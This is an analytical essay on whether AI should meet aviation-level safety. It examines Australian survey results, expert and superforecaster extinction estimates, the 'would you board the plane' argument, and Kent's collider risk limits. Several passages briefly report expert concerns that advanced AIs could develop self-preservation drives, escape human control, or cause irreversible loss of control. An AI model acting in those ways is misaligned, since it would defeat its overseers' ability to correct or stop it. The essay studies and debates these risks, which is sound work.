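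Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues raised the same problem for cars. They distinguished functional safety, which concerns hardware and software faults, from nominal safety, which concerns whether the car makes sensible decisions when nothing is broken. A failure-rate target borrowed from conventional aviation mostly addresses functional safety, so meeting it would not show that an air taxi flies as well as a good pilot.

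### How far the lesson extends to other AI

Some uses of general-purpose AI resemble driving because the system takes over a task that people already do, and someone counts people's mistakes. Researchers can then compare the system's record with people's, and the standard can tighten as evidence accumulates. The use of robotaxis suggests that some people will use such a system long before most of the public considers it safe, particularly if it offers them something else they value. However, a general-purpose model does thousands of tasks, and a good record in one is weak evidence of how well it does the others. For many of these tasks, nobody has measured how often people make mistakes.

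Ridership also shows acceptance only among people who choose to ride. Pedestrians don't get that choice, although on present figures they benefit. Waymo reports 7 crashes that injured pedestrians where human drivers would have had 93. If a general-purpose system made a catastrophe more likely, enthusiasm among its users would not show that everyone else accepted the risk, and there would be no count of injuries to reassure them.

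A robotaxi company can also match its response to the size of the problem. Waymo stopped driving on freeways for more than two months in 2026, kept its other services running, and then gradually returned to freeways. Each crash harms a limited number of people and gives engineers evidence they can use. A gradual release is much less reassuring when the first serious failure could be too large to recover from.

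Opinions about driverless cars are also related to opinions about AI. Rafe and Das (2026), in *Community Driving-Safety Deterioration as a Push Factor for Public Endorsement*, analysed a nationally representative American survey and found that people who were more excited than concerned about AI in daily life rated AI's driving much more favourably. Some of the distrust of robotaxis may therefore come from broader worries about AI, and a better crash record might not remove it.

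## Does the public want AI to be as safe as flying?

Researchers can compare robotaxis' crash record with the safety standards people ask for. No comparable record exists for AI catastrophes, so Noetel compared what Australians say they expect with forecasts of how likely a catastrophe is. In the 2025 Survey Assessing Risks from Artificial Intelligence (SARA), 94% of respondents expected airline-level safety from AI. Noetel says AI is at least 4,000 times riskier than flying. He uses this gap to argue against Australia's Productivity Commission, a government advisory body that wants AI-specific regulation to be a "last resort".

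Australian campaigners were comparing AI with aviation before Noetel published these results. *Aussies more scared than excited about AI*, in Information Age, reports that Australians for AI Safety argued shortly before the 2025 federal election that strong safety regulation had allowed aviation to flourish. The survey seems to add evidence of public demand to that argument, though how much depends on what respondents thought they were agreeing to.

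### What did the 94% agree to?

Noetel writes that respondents expect AI systems to "meet or exceed" aviation's safety standards. The University of Queensland's *New research reveals a huge AI safety expectation gap* (2026) repeats the result and refers to a technical report compiled on 26 November 2025. Neither the article nor the announcement gives the exact question, the answer options, or the sampling and weighting methods. They also don't specify whether respondents saw aviation's death rate before answering, or whether "AI systems" meant individual products or the whole technology.

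Sampling is probably the smaller problem. SARA's 2024 edition recruited 1,141 adults from an online panel, with quotas for gender, age and state or territory, and used census data to adjust the answers. If the 2025 edition used similar methods, the sampling error on a result of 94% would be less than two percentage points.

The question's wording could matter far more. "Expect" can express a demand or a prediction, and someone who predicts that AI will be as safe as flying might still accept less. Respondents who saw aviation's death rate may have anchored on it, and those who did not may have pictured something closer to the risk of driving. Unless the question mentioned the cost of the extra safety, respondents could also agree without considering it. The Americans surveyed in 2013, who had to consider whether more safety was worth its cost, said airlines could be slightly riskier.

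The standard depends on what "AI systems" means. If it means a product such as a chatbot, the nearest equivalent of a flight might be a conversation. A chatbot that held a billion conversations a day and killed one person per 30 million conversations would cause about 12,000 deaths a year, about 80 times the 150 airline deaths a year that Noetel gives. Although the chatbot would match aviation's risk per use, few of the 94% would be likely to call it as safe as flying.

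If respondents had the whole technology in mind, yearly deaths are a more natural measure, and a possible catastrophe would account for most of them. Noetel's ratio makes sense only on this second reading.

### Where the 4,000 comes from

Noetel does not explain how he calculated the ratio, but his figures closely match one reconstruction based on forecasts from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which ran from June to October 2022. *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* describes the tournament's two groups of participants: experts in subjects relevant to existential risk, and "superforecasters", who have a record of accurate short-range predictions.

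The tournament defined a catastrophe as the death of more than 10% of humanity within five years, and extinction as a fall in population below 5,000. The median superforecaster put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100 at 2.13% and the chance of extinction from AI at 0.38%. The median AI expert's figures were 12% and 3%. The superforecasters' figures lead to the lower ratio as follows:

1. A catastrophe that kills 10% of 8 billion people kills 800 million. A 2.13% chance of this is about 17 million expected deaths.
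2. Extinction kills all 8 billion. A 0.38% chance of this is about 30 million expected deaths.
3. The total is about 47 million expected deaths, or about 632,500 a year over 75 years.
4. Dividing by 150 airline deaths a year gives about 4,200.

The same steps with the experts' figures give about 29,900, and Noetel reports 30,000. Catastrophe alone gives ratios of 1,500 and 8,500, and extinction alone gives 2,700 and 21,300, so neither reproduces his two ratios. The reconstruction also roughly fits his image of five Dreamliners crashing every day, since 632,500 deaths a year is about 1,730 a day, or about 350 per aircraft.

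Noetel says the range of 2% to 12% came from people with "proven track records in rigorous prediction tournaments". If the reconstruction is right, that describes only the superforecasters, whose estimate is at the bottom of the range. The 12% came from people chosen for their knowledge of AI.

### How far the ratio moves

The table changes one or two assumptions at a time and leaves the rest of the reconstruction alone.

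| Assumption | Ratio, superforecasters | Ratio, AI experts |
|---|---|---|
| Reconstruction of Noetel's figures | 4,200 | 29,900 |
| Extinction counted only once | 3,900 | 27,700 |
| Extinction counted once, and other catastrophes kill 25% of humanity | 5,800 | 37,300 |
| Airline deaths as in 2023 (72) | 8,800 | 62,200 |
| Airline deaths as in 2025 (387) | 1,600 | 11,600 |
| Catastrophe forecasts for 2030 instead of 2100, extinction left out | 70 | 2,300 |

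Every extinction is also a catastrophe, so adding the two forecasts counts extinction twice. Correcting this lowers the ratios by only about 7%. The death toll of a catastrophe short of extinction is a larger source of uncertainty, because 800 million is the minimum under the tournament's definition.

Airline deaths vary much more from year to year. The superforecasters' ratio is more than five times as large with ICAO's 2023 count as with the 2025 count, although the AI figures are the same in both calculations. Noetel's figure of 150 deaths is reasonable for a typical year, since a risk of 1 in 30 million for each of about 5 billion passengers gives about 165 deaths.

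The timing of the risk matters most. Noetel presents the five daily crashes as the risk that Australians "currently face", but the calculation spreads a risk that runs to 2100 evenly over 75 years, and the forecasters expected most of it to come later. Superforecasters put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2030 at only 0.01%, and experts put it at 0.35%. Averaged over the eight years from 2022, the superforecasters' figure implies about 10,000 expected deaths a year, which is roughly 70 times the number of airline deaths but far fewer than five Dreamliner crashes a day would cause.

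All these forecasts predate ChatGPT, and the same people might give higher near-term figures today. The Forecasting Research Institute, which ran the tournament, has since asked a newer panel about a catastrophe of the same size directly caused by AI, as *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* describes. Forecasts of such an event may also be too inaccurate to use.

How alarming the result looks also depends on what it is divided by. Dividing the superforecasters' figure of 632,500 deaths a year by 8 billion people gives a yearly risk of about 1 in 12,600 per person. That is close to the risk of dying on South Korea's roads, and slightly below the British regulator's suggested limit of 1 in 10,000 for people living near a hazardous plant. The experts' figures give about 1 in 1,800, well above the limit.

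A person would have to take about 2,400 flights a year, or six or seven a day, to face a 1 in 12,600 risk from flying. The ratio reaches 4,200 because the world's population averages less than one flight per person a year. For somebody who takes ten flights a year, the same forecasts imply that AI is about 240 times as dangerous as flying. So "4,000 times riskier than flying" compares the expected deaths from AI with all the deaths that the world's airlines cause, not with the risk of a single flight or of a frequent flyer's year of flights.

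### Newer and higher expert estimates

Noetel's group has since collected estimates that look much worse. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 272 AI experts from 37 countries in late 2025. It used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, see one another's answers and reasons, and can then revise their own. For each of 24 kinds of risk, experts who knew the subject estimated the probability of five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic. They gave 18 of the risks at least a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe within five years if companies and governments carried on as usual.

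These estimates can't replace the tournament's in the ratio, because "catastrophic" has a much looser meaning here. An outcome counts as catastrophic if it causes more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in financial losses, or damage of similar scale to things like democracy and privacy. A cyberattack could therefore be catastrophic without killing anyone. Saeri and colleagues point out this difference, and warn that experts who volunteer for surveys about AI risk may be more worried than other experts. They also did not ask for the chance that at least one of the 24 risks would cause a catastrophe, and adding the percentages together would not give that chance.

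Saeri and colleagues argue that many frameworks for managing risk would treat a 10% chance of catastrophe in five years as intolerable. That conclusion doesn't depend on the airline comparison, because a 10% chance of losing a million lives or $100 billion would be alarming on its own.

### Would people take a 1% risk?

SARA also asked about trade-offs. These answers are better evidence of acceptable risk than the 94% figure, because respondents had to give something up. Eighty per cent would support delaying advanced AI by ten years to cut the risk of catastrophe from 5% to 0.5%, and a majority would support even a 50-year delay. Half would not accept a 1% risk of catastrophe in return for solving climate change and extending lifespans by 20 years.

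Noetel's summary does not define the catastrophe in these questions or say how long the risk lasts. If it means the deaths of 800 million people by 2100, the reconstruction's arithmetic can convert each answer into the airline standard:

| Chance of catastrophe by 2100 | Expected deaths compared with airlines |
|---|---|
| 5% (without the delay) | 3,600 times |
| 1% (the risk half would refuse) | 710 times |
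| 0.5% (after the delay) | 360 times |
| 0.0014%, or 1 in 71,000 | equal |

The delay had 80% support, even though it would leave AI far short of the airline standard. People who want AI to be as safe as flying could support a tenfold improvement as a step towards that, but so could people who would be content with a 0.5% risk. The answers therefore don't show which standard supporters want.

The answers to the 1% question are harder to reconcile with the 94% who chose the airline standard. If half refused the 1% risk, the other half accepted it or were unsure. At most 6% of the sample had not chosen that standard, so if everyone answered both questions, at least 44% expected AI to be as safe as flying but did not rule out a risk about 700 times higher.

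Respondents may have been willing to relax their standard for a large enough reward, and 20 more years of life is worth far more than a plane trip. If so, the 94% figure reflects what people want from AI in ordinary circumstances and shouldn't be treated as a fixed limit. It may also be that few respondents worked out how small a risk the airline standard implies, since a limit of 1 in 71,000 is hard to picture.

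The half who refused turned down a bargain that looks very good in expected years of life. Giving 8 billion people 20 more years each adds 160 billion years. Even if the catastrophe were extinction, and each victim lost 40 years, the expected loss from a 1% chance of it would be 3.2 billion years, a fiftieth of the gain. This calculation leaves out future generations, who would lose everything, and treats the promised benefits as certain. Respondents may have cared about future generations and doubted the benefits. They may also have thought that nobody has the right to gamble with everyone else's life, whatever the odds. Any of these would be a reason to refuse a 1% risk, but none of them implies that the limit should be the airline death rate. The refusals show only that these people's limit is below 1%, which is 700 times the airline standard.

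The delay question also assumed a larger cut in risk than a delay may achieve. Saeri and colleagues asked their experts what would happen if companies and governments took pragmatic, cost-effective precautions. The experts' estimate for dangerous capabilities, the risk with the highest chance of catastrophe, fell by slightly less than half, from 21.5% to 12%. A ten-year delay is a much stronger measure, but it might not cut the risk tenfold, and support could fall if people thought it would only halve the risk.

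Many Australians may not believe the risk is as high as SARA's question supposed. In October 2025 the polling firm Roy Morgan asked 1,413 of them whether AI presents a risk of human extinction in the next two decades, and 75% said no. Extinction is a narrower outcome than catastrophe, and 20 years is shorter than the rest of the century, so the two results are compatible. But SARA's respondents were probably accepting a 5% risk for the sake of the question. Their support for a delay shows what they would want if the risk were that high, and a government that proposed a delay would first have to persuade them that the risk is that high.

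### Polls that leave out the middle

Most other Australian polls on AI risk don't name a probability or a standard, and their results depend heavily on the answer options. For example, Minderoo, an Australian philanthropic foundation, surveyed a nationally representative sample of 2,010 adults for its *AI attitudes report February 2026* (2026). Respondents preferred a balanced approach to regulation when they could choose one, but without that option, 69% chose strict rules. The balanced option was also the most popular in the focus groups described in Minderoo's *AI attitudes report August 2025* (2025), even though participants almost unanimously felt that AI was moving far too fast.

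SARA's respondents faced a similar forced choice. Noetel reports that 74% worried more about the government regulating AI too little, and 26% about it regulating too much. In another question, 72% wanted the government to put managing risks ahead of driving innovation. Both results are close to Minderoo's 69%, so SARA's respondents were probably not unusual. But some might have preferred a middle course, and people who lean towards caution when forced to choose do not necessarily want a standard as strict as aviation's.

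Polls on whether AI's risks outweigh its benefits differ as well. Minderoo's February survey found that 46% of Australians thought so. The Lowy Institute, a think tank, put the share at 64% in March 2026 and 65% in its latest poll, up from 52% in 2024, according to Xinhua's *Majority of Australians believe AI risks outweigh benefits* (2026). Opinion is unlikely to have shifted by 18 points between February and March, so the gap probably comes from differences in the questions or samples. The rise since 2024 is more informative because it comes from a single pollster. It shows growing concern but is little help in judging how much risk people would accept, since someone can think the risks outweigh the benefits at almost any level of risk.

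The public also knows little about existing policy. SARA found that 83% believe regulation lags behind the technology, but Minderoo found that only 9% had heard of Australia's AI Safety Institute or its National AI Plan. People could be right that the rules are inadequate without knowing what they are. Noetel found that nine in ten say safeguards such as mandatory testing, independent audits and incident reporting would increase their trust. This finding is more useful to a regulator than the airline figure because a government could require these safeguards.

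A survey about AI agents, programs that carry out tasks for their users, came closer to measuring what safety people require of a product. The market research firm Conjointly surveyed 1,442 Australian adults in October 2026. Laguilles (2026) reports in *Australians wary of personal AI agents, survey finds* that 26% would consider using a personal agent and 51% would not. Half would not let one do any of ten common tasks without checking with them first. Only 25% approved of the most popular task, adding items to a shopping list.

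An unwanted item on a shopping list is a trivial harm, so the risk of death can't explain why three-quarters of people withheld permission. They may want control over what someone does on their behalf, or they may see no need for the help. Airline passengers hand over control completely, but many people seem to want a chance to refuse before an AI agent acts, which the airline standard doesn't include.

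### People use AI anyway

Despite these doubts, many Australians already use AI. Melbourne Business School found that half use it regularly, although 78% are concerned about negative outcomes and only 30% believe that the benefits outweigh the risks. On average, 37% had experienced or seen the negative outcomes. Almost half of adults have used generative AI, which produces text, images and other content, according to a report the Australian National University produced with Google (*Almost half of Australian adults have used Generative AI*, 2026). Minderoo (2026) found that more people used AI daily in January 2026 than six months earlier.

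Robotaxi riders could all belong to the small minority with undemanding standards, but there are too many regular AI users for them all to belong to it. If half the population uses AI regularly and only 6% did not choose the airline standard, most users must have chosen it. They also don't seem to think that companies have met it. Only 23% of SARA's respondents trust technology companies to ensure that AI is safe, so many people are using products from companies they don't trust to make them safe.

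One interpretation is that people don't mean what they tell pollsters. A passenger who believed an airline was 4,000 times more dangerous than normal would stay home, so people who keep using AI must not hold it to that standard. This would be a fair inference about the products themselves. Someone who asks a chatbot for a recipe has evidently decided that the conversation is worth the risk, and for most uses the risk of death is probably tiny.

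People's use of AI is poor evidence that they accept its risk of catastrophe. Revealed preference works only when people can avoid a risk by changing their own behaviour. An Australian who gives up chatbots has almost no effect on whether a laboratory overseas builds something dangerous, and would still be exposed if it did. Using AI gives that person its benefits with almost no added risk of catastrophe. Someone can sensibly use AI every day and vote for a ten-year delay, just as someone can drive to work and want stricter speed limits.

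People who hold back from using AI also mainly cite concerns other than danger to life. In SARA, when asked what stops people from using it, 57% named privacy and 32% said they did not trust the companies that make it, and aviation's death rate measures neither concern.

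## Is refusing to board a risky plane a fair comparison for AI catastrophe?

Noetel's 4,000-fold ratio is one way to compare AI with flying, but a more popular way is to ask people whether they would board a risky plane. *You Can Have the Blue Pill or the Red Pill* (Harari, Harris and Raskin, 2023), an essay in The New York Times, opens with a reader about to board a plane when half of its engineers say it has a 10% chance of crashing and killing everyone on board. The figures come from a 2022 survey of more than 700 AI researchers, half of whom put the chance of human extinction from future AI, or of similarly permanent and severe disempowerment, at 10% or more.

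The comparison returned in September 2026. Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, and said that it and OpenAI were "gambling with our lives", according to Franzen (2026), in *Why I'm not worried about AI killing us all*. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's research on alignment (getting AI systems to pursue the goals people intend), agreed that AI could kill all humans. He added, "I personally think it is >10% within the next decade", as VandeHei and Allen (2026), in *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans*, reported. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* then asked readers to imagine a similar warning before takeoff from Boeing's head of safety. At the end of November, a flight attendant gave the warning in a newsletter by BrooklynDad_Defiant! (2026), *Would You Board a Plane With a 10% Chance of Crashing?*

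The argument has four steps:

1. Nobody should board a plane if half of its engineers think it has at least a 10% chance of crashing and killing everyone on board.
2. Half of the AI researchers surveyed think future AI has at least a 10% chance of killing or permanently disempowering everyone.
3. Nothing about AI makes a chance of that size more acceptable than it would be on a plane.
4. So nobody should go ahead with advanced AI while the chance is that high.

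Most of the dispute is about the third step, which Harari and colleagues leave unstated. They conclude that companies should slow down to whatever speed lets society get AI right, which is a milder demand than a ban.

The second step is also weaker than it looks, because the other half of the researchers gave a chance below 10%, the question covered disempowerment as well as death, and the essay gives no date for the catastrophe. The Axios version fits the recent warnings better in one respect, because its head of safety is talking about the next generation of aircraft, so a passenger could believe him and still board today's flight.

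In *Big Bang, Low Bar*, the philosopher Huw Price (2024) argues that the more disastrous a failure would be, the less likely it has to be before anyone can safely ignore it. He assumed about 100,000 commercial flights a day and three serious accidents a year, or roughly one accident per 10 million flights. He proposed this rate as a "very crude upper bound" on the acceptable risk from AI that threatens the whole species, because an aircraft carries a few hundred people and the AI failure would kill eight billion.

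### Counted crashes and estimated catastrophes

A day after the essay appeared, the mathematician Noah Giansiracusa (2023) called the comparison "wildly misleading" because flight safety rests on well-understood physics and plenty of data, whereas the AI estimates are "just made-up numbers". Other critics made similar objections to Hubinger's 10%. Gold (2026), in *Please stop quantifying your AI existential risk vibes*, complained that people who hear a probability assume it is based on expertise and evidence. Nobody has observed an extinction caused by AI, and no field has a record of predicting one. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor had already argued in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* that governments should not base policy on such estimates.

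The estimates do look unreliable. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) cites one AI researcher who puts the chance of catastrophe at 99% and another who considers it effectively zero. In the 2022 forecasting tournament, answers within nearly every group ran from 0% to about 75%, according to *Stop trusting the extinction math* (Shendruk, 2026). Even one person's figures can vary widely. *The Problem* (Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues, 2025) quotes the Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton giving a 10% chance that AI wipes out humanity within 20 years, and saying in April 2024 that he actually thought the existential risk was above 50%.

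Field surveyed 111 AI experts to find out why they disagree. Their beliefs fell into two clusters, one treating AI as a tool that people can control and the other as a potential agent that people can't control. About a third of all respondents thought people could always turn off an AI that behaved badly, while half expected advanced AIs to develop drives for self-preservation. Engineers who disagree about a wing can test it until it breaks, but nobody can run a similar test on the AI systems these experts disagree about because they haven't been built yet.

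The least worried respondents were also the least familiar with research on AI safety. They may be complacent because they don't know the arguments, or people who already worry may be more likely to read the research. Only about a tenth of the experts Field emailed took part, so the percentages are rough. Still, 77% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, which is far more agreement than anyone has found on how probable a catastrophe is.

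Price replies that counted and judged risks differ in degree. In 1986 engineers warned that cold weather could make seals fail on the space shuttle Challenger. They had no large statistical trials to cite. Managers overruled them, and the launch killed all seven people on board. Decisions about risk often depend on imprecise and contested judgements, which are unavoidable when doing nothing is also a choice. However, the Challenger engineers worked for the company that supplied the seals and had data on how the seals behaved. Price concedes that the engineers' expertise was exceptionally clear, and that major figures in AI are on both sides of the debate.

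The critics are right that the 10% figure is not a measurement, but not having a measured risk is a poor reason to board the plane. We know so much about crash rates partly because regulators make manufacturers analyse their designs and then count what goes wrong. If a manufacturer told the FAA that nobody could say how likely a plane's wings were to come off, the FAA would not conclude that the plane was safe.

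The estimate could also be badly wrong without making much difference to the decision. Someone might give Hubinger's figure only a 1 in 100 chance of being right and otherwise expect no danger. They should still put the chance of extinction within a decade at 0.1%, about 14,000 times a passenger's average risk of dying on a flight.

This reasoning has a well-known flaw, which philosophers call Pascal's mugging. Anyone could stop any activity by claiming that it might destroy the world, since even a tiny chance of that outweighs ordinary benefits. Price answers that the claimed probabilities for AI are far from tiny, but Giansiracusa says those probabilities are made up. A better answer is to look at the reasons behind them, such as how an AI system might escape control and whether anyone could stop it. Gold would accept this, because he thinks AI poses serious risks and wants researchers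 to explain how things could go wrong without attaching a percentage.

Giansiracusa also distrusted the experts' motives. Airlines gain nothing by telling passengers that flying is dangerous, but AI companies benefit when people think their products are immensely powerful. Serazio (2026) makes a similar case in *AI might “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch*. Some people took Hubinger's post for marketing because Anthropic was weeks away from selling shares to the public. Coxon, who had just given up his job, denied that the warnings were a stunt. VandeHei and Allen had spent months talking to dozens of people inside the companies and found them increasingly frightened.

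People can be sincerely frightened and still be wrong. Using the superforecasters' estimates instead of those from people who work in AI avoids the question of motive. Their median estimate of the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 is 0.38%, which still implies thousands of times as many expected deaths as airlines cause.

### Nobody can stay at the gate

Unlike a passenger who can refuse to board a risky plane, a person who dislikes the odds on AI can't opt out, which is why Harari and colleagues accused technology companies of racing to "put all of humanity on that plane". This makes the AI risk harder to justify, since people demand much more safety when somebody else imposes a risk on them.

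"Would you still board?" is a poor guide to what anyone should do about AI, because a passenger who refuses to fly escapes the danger completely, while an AI company that stops may only let its rivals overtake it. Suppose five companies each contribute equally to a 10% risk and one of them stops. The risk falls to about 8% at best, and it may not fall at all if the others hire its staff and serve its customers. An engineer could therefore believe AI is dangerous and still help build it, thinking that less careful people would otherwise do the job, although this is a convenient excuse that every company can use at once.

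For AI, the nearest equivalent of refusing to board is a rule that grounds every plane. VandeHei and Allen report that AI companies are moving at full speed while practically begging for regulation or a global pause. A pause would also affect people who never agreed to it. Someone dying of a disease that AI might help cure could reasonably want development to continue, and would lose from a delay that healthy people chose. Since pausing and continuing both impose something on somebody, the decision needs a public process that can bind everyone, which boarding a plane doesn't involve.

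### A flight or an operation

The imaginary passenger gives up very little by refusing, because there will be another flight. The philosopher Nick Bostrom thinks this is the wrong comparison for superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), he compares it to risky surgery for a condition that will otherwise kill the patient, which is ordinary mortality. About 170,000 people die every day, according to a passage that Olle Häggström quotes in *full speed ahead*, his criticism of the paper. If superintelligence could prevent most of those deaths, each day of delay would mean more deaths. Bostrom concludes that even a high chance of catastrophe is often worth accepting.

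Suppose people have 40 years left on average, and would have 1,400 years if superintelligence went well. Their life expectancy would rise even if the chance of catastrophe were 97%, because a 3% chance of 1,400 years gives an average of 42 years. But killing 97% of people outright so that the other 3% could live for 1,400 years would raise the average by the same amount. Few people would agree to that, so most people must care about something besides the average.

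A patient also chooses whether to have an operation. A LessWrong comment on *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* complains that Bostrom leaves out the patient's preferences and lets a social planner decide. People may want the world to continue for their children, or to live in a world they understand. Half of the respondents in the Australian survey turned down a bargain of this kind with only a 1% risk of catastrophe.

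Bostrom limits his analysis in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* to people who are alive now, and according to an accompanying note, other important factors would affect the best timing overall. The largest is probably future generations. The surgery comparison suits individuals much better than the species, because every patient eventually dies without treatment, while humanity need not.

Still, Bostrom is right that delay could mean more deaths, and we can estimate how many. At 170,000 deaths a day, about 62 million people die each year, or 0.76% of the world's population. If superintelligence ended all death on the day it arrived, which is a very generous assumption, a one-year delay would save more lives than it lost, on average, if it reduced the chance of extinction by more than 0.76 percentage points. Gowers (2026) calculates in *How worried should we be about extinction risk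 from AI?* that cutting the risk by 0.1 percentage points would save more than eight million lives on average, which is about 48 days of the world's deaths.

Somebody who thinks the risk is 10%, and that a year of work would reduce it to 9%, should want the delay even on Bostrom's terms, while somebody who thinks a year would change nothing should not. Harari and colleagues avoid this calculation by saying that the height of AI's "skyscraper of benefits" doesn't matter if the foundation collapses. That would be true if collapse were certain, but at a 10% risk the benefits matter a great deal, and so does whether people could have them later at a lower risk.

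### No investigators afterwards

An air crash kills at most a few hundred people in the aircraft, and investigators can help prevent the next one, but nobody could learn from an extinction. Paul Christiano, who once led alignment research at OpenAI and joined its board in September 2026, sees a "meaningful risk" of "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control" in the very near term, according to Chivers (2026), in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning*. The loss of control he describes could be permanent even if many people survived it.

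This difference strengthens the case for refusing. It also makes the airline record a misleading model for reaching safety, because airlines could fail many times along the way. Smaller failures can help AI companies prevent a catastrophe only if they resemble it. The AI Incident Database holds over 1,600 incidents, according to Shendruk. In one, scammers used fake videos of Canada's prime minister to take nearly $1 million from an 86-year-old woman. Banks could learn from that case, but it is of little use for working out how to keep control of a superintelligence.

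### Harms that kill nobody

The fraud also shows how much the boarding argument leaves out, since a count of expected deaths would put its harm at zero. Franzen worries less about extinction than about people using AI to oppress, hurt and kill each other, and a comparison with crashes would count only the killing. The 2023 essay has the same problem. After the plane analogy, Harari and colleagues write mostly about how AI could manipulate language, culture and elections, and a crash is a poor comparison for any of these.

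Some critics think talk of extinction draws attention away from harms that are already happening. Price sees no reason to choose between the two, because the same institutions will have to deal with both, and early decisions about AI may limit later ones. He accepts, though, that somebody has to divide limited money and attention between them.

A more technical complaint is that nobody has said what would count as a crash in the case of AI. Benthall (2026), in *the potential of AI to cause human extinction (or similarly bad outcomes)*, breaks risk into a hazard, the things exposed to it, and how vulnerable they are. If AI helped someone design a deadly virus, the virus would be the direct hazard, and the world could also protect itself by spending more on public health. Benthall also asks what could be "similarly bad" to extinction, as another Anthropic researcher had put it.

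The boarding argument is much vaguer than the standard it is based on, because aircraft certification requires an exact description of each failure condition. A passenger can take a warning seriously without knowing which part will break, but an engineer needs to know that to fix it, and a regulator needs to know it to set a limit.

### What the airline standard would allow

If commercial flying kills 150 people in a typical year, and the world has 8.2 billion people, a yearly extinction risk of 1.8 in 100 million would cause the same number of expected deaths. Hubinger's figure, taken as exactly 10% and spread evenly over ten years, is about 1% a year, or 86 million expected deaths annually. That is some 570,000 times as many as flying causes. A risk that size would more than double the average person's current chance of dying in a given year.

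| Risk or limit | Chance of extinction in a year | Expected deaths a year | Compared with airlines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same expected deaths as airlines | 1.8 in 100 million | 150 | equal |
| Price's bound, applied once a year | 1 in 10 million | 820 | 5.5 times |
| Price's bound, applied to each of 100 model releases a year | 1 in 100,000 | 82,000 | 550 times |
| Hinton's 10% over 20 years | 1 in 190 | 43 million | 290,000 times |
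| Hubinger's 10% over ten years | 1 in 95 | 86 million | 570,000 times |

Hinton and Hubinger both put the risk at 10%, but Hinton's estimate covers a period twice as long, so his estimate of the yearly risk is half as large. People who quote a probability without its period can easily miss this difference.

The unit matters even more for Price's bound, because "one in 10 million" has no meaning as a limit until somebody says what it applies to. Applying it to each of 100 model releases in a year, instead of once a year, allows a hundred times as many expected deaths. Applying it to each of a billion chatbot conversations a day, a unit nobody would choose, would allow 100 expected extinctions a day.

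Even the release is an awkward unit for measuring risk, because people can go on using and copying a model for years, whereas a flight ends when the aircraft lands. Two models built in the same way may also share a flaw, and adding up their risks as if they were independent would then give the wrong total.

Price's bound also doesn't match aviation's expected deaths. Airline accidents kill about four people per million flights. One AI release would have the same expected death toll as one flight if its chance of causing extinction were about 1 in 2 quadrillion. Price's bound allows a chance about 200 million times higher.

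### Kent's limit for colliders

The physicist Adrian Kent had tried to derive an acceptable extinction risk about twenty years earlier. In 1999, some people feared that a new particle collider at Brookhaven, in the United States, could create a strangelet, a hypothetical kind of matter that might absorb ordinary nuclei and grow until it had consumed the Earth. Physicists had strong theoretical reasons to think this was impossible. Cosmic rays also cause similar collisions in nature, and because the Moon had survived 4.5 billion years of them and stars were not vanishing, two groups could calculate an upper limit on the danger.

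One group put the chance of catastrophe below 2 in 100 million over the collider's ten years, and called this bound "safe and stringent". In *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*, Kent (2003) multiplied the bound by the six billion people then alive and got 120 expected deaths. He doubted that any government would have approved an experiment certain to kill 120 people. A second group had described a limit of about 1 in 10,000 as leaving "a comfortable margin of error", but removed such reassurances after Kent criticised them.

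These figures were upper limits rather than estimates, and the true risk may well have been zero. Kent argued that the limits could not show the collider was safe without help from the theory. *Agencies and Science-Experiment Risk* (2016), a legal study, repeats his warning that a one in 500 million chance of disaster each year would not make the collider safe to run for 500 million years, because the Earth would probably be destroyed in that time. The study also describes a gap in the evidence, which is that short-lived strangelets might decay harmlessly in space but do damage in a laboratory.

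Kent looked for a better limit in Britain's rules for disposing of nuclear waste:

1. The rules require operators to keep reducing the risk of serious harm to the people most exposed until it is below 1 in a million a year.
2. An accident of this kind would typically kill fewer than ten people. Taking five as typical, the rules allow about five millionths of an expected death each year.
3. Extinction would kill six billion people. To cause no more expected deaths than the waste site, its yearly chance would have to be below about 1 in a million billion, or 10⁻¹⁵.

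He then added future generations. If ten billion people at a time lived for 100 years each, and humanity lasted another billion years, extinction would prevent about 10¹⁷ lives. That is ten million times the number alive at any one time, so the limit falls by the same factor, to 10⁻²².

The second limit is much more controversial. British radiation policy protects people who will live in the future, but people who would never be born are a different case, and Kent concedes that it is hard to say who bears the loss. His test compares a disaster that kills everybody with one that kills almost everybody but leaves the planet habitable. Anyone who thinks the first is far worse must place a high value on future lives, since the number of immediate deaths is almost the same.

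Kent also assumes that a small chance of killing everyone is at least as bad as killing the expected number of people for certain. He bases this on the principle that rational people avoid risk. Some people would prefer the small chance, because with an extinction risk of 1.8 in 100 million a year, most likely nobody would die over a century, whereas airlines would kill about 15,000 people.

Kent's first limit is about 18 million times as strict as the one that matches airline deaths. Both come from ordinary safety standards, but the waste rule behind the first covers a single site, while the airline figure covers a worldwide industry that people value highly. Kent thought the objection that he had ignored benefits was partly fair. A cost-benefit argument might justify running the collider, but it could not show that the risk was negligible, which is what the physicists had told the public.

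Other physicists proposed an "asteroid test", under which an artificial extinction risk is acceptable if it is smaller than the natural risk from asteroids, about one in a billion a year. Kent doubted that a natural risk could justify adding an avoidable one. Similarly, few people would accept "everyone dies eventually" as a defense from an industry that killed 10,000 bystanders a year.

It may be impossible to show that a technology meets limits as low as Kent's. In a companion paper, *Problems with empirical bounds for strangelet production at RHIC*, he points out that even a one-in-a-million chance of an error in the safety argument is alarmingly high when the aim is to rule out a global catastrophe. Testing also has limits, and AI has no equivalent of the Moon's long survival as evidence of safety.

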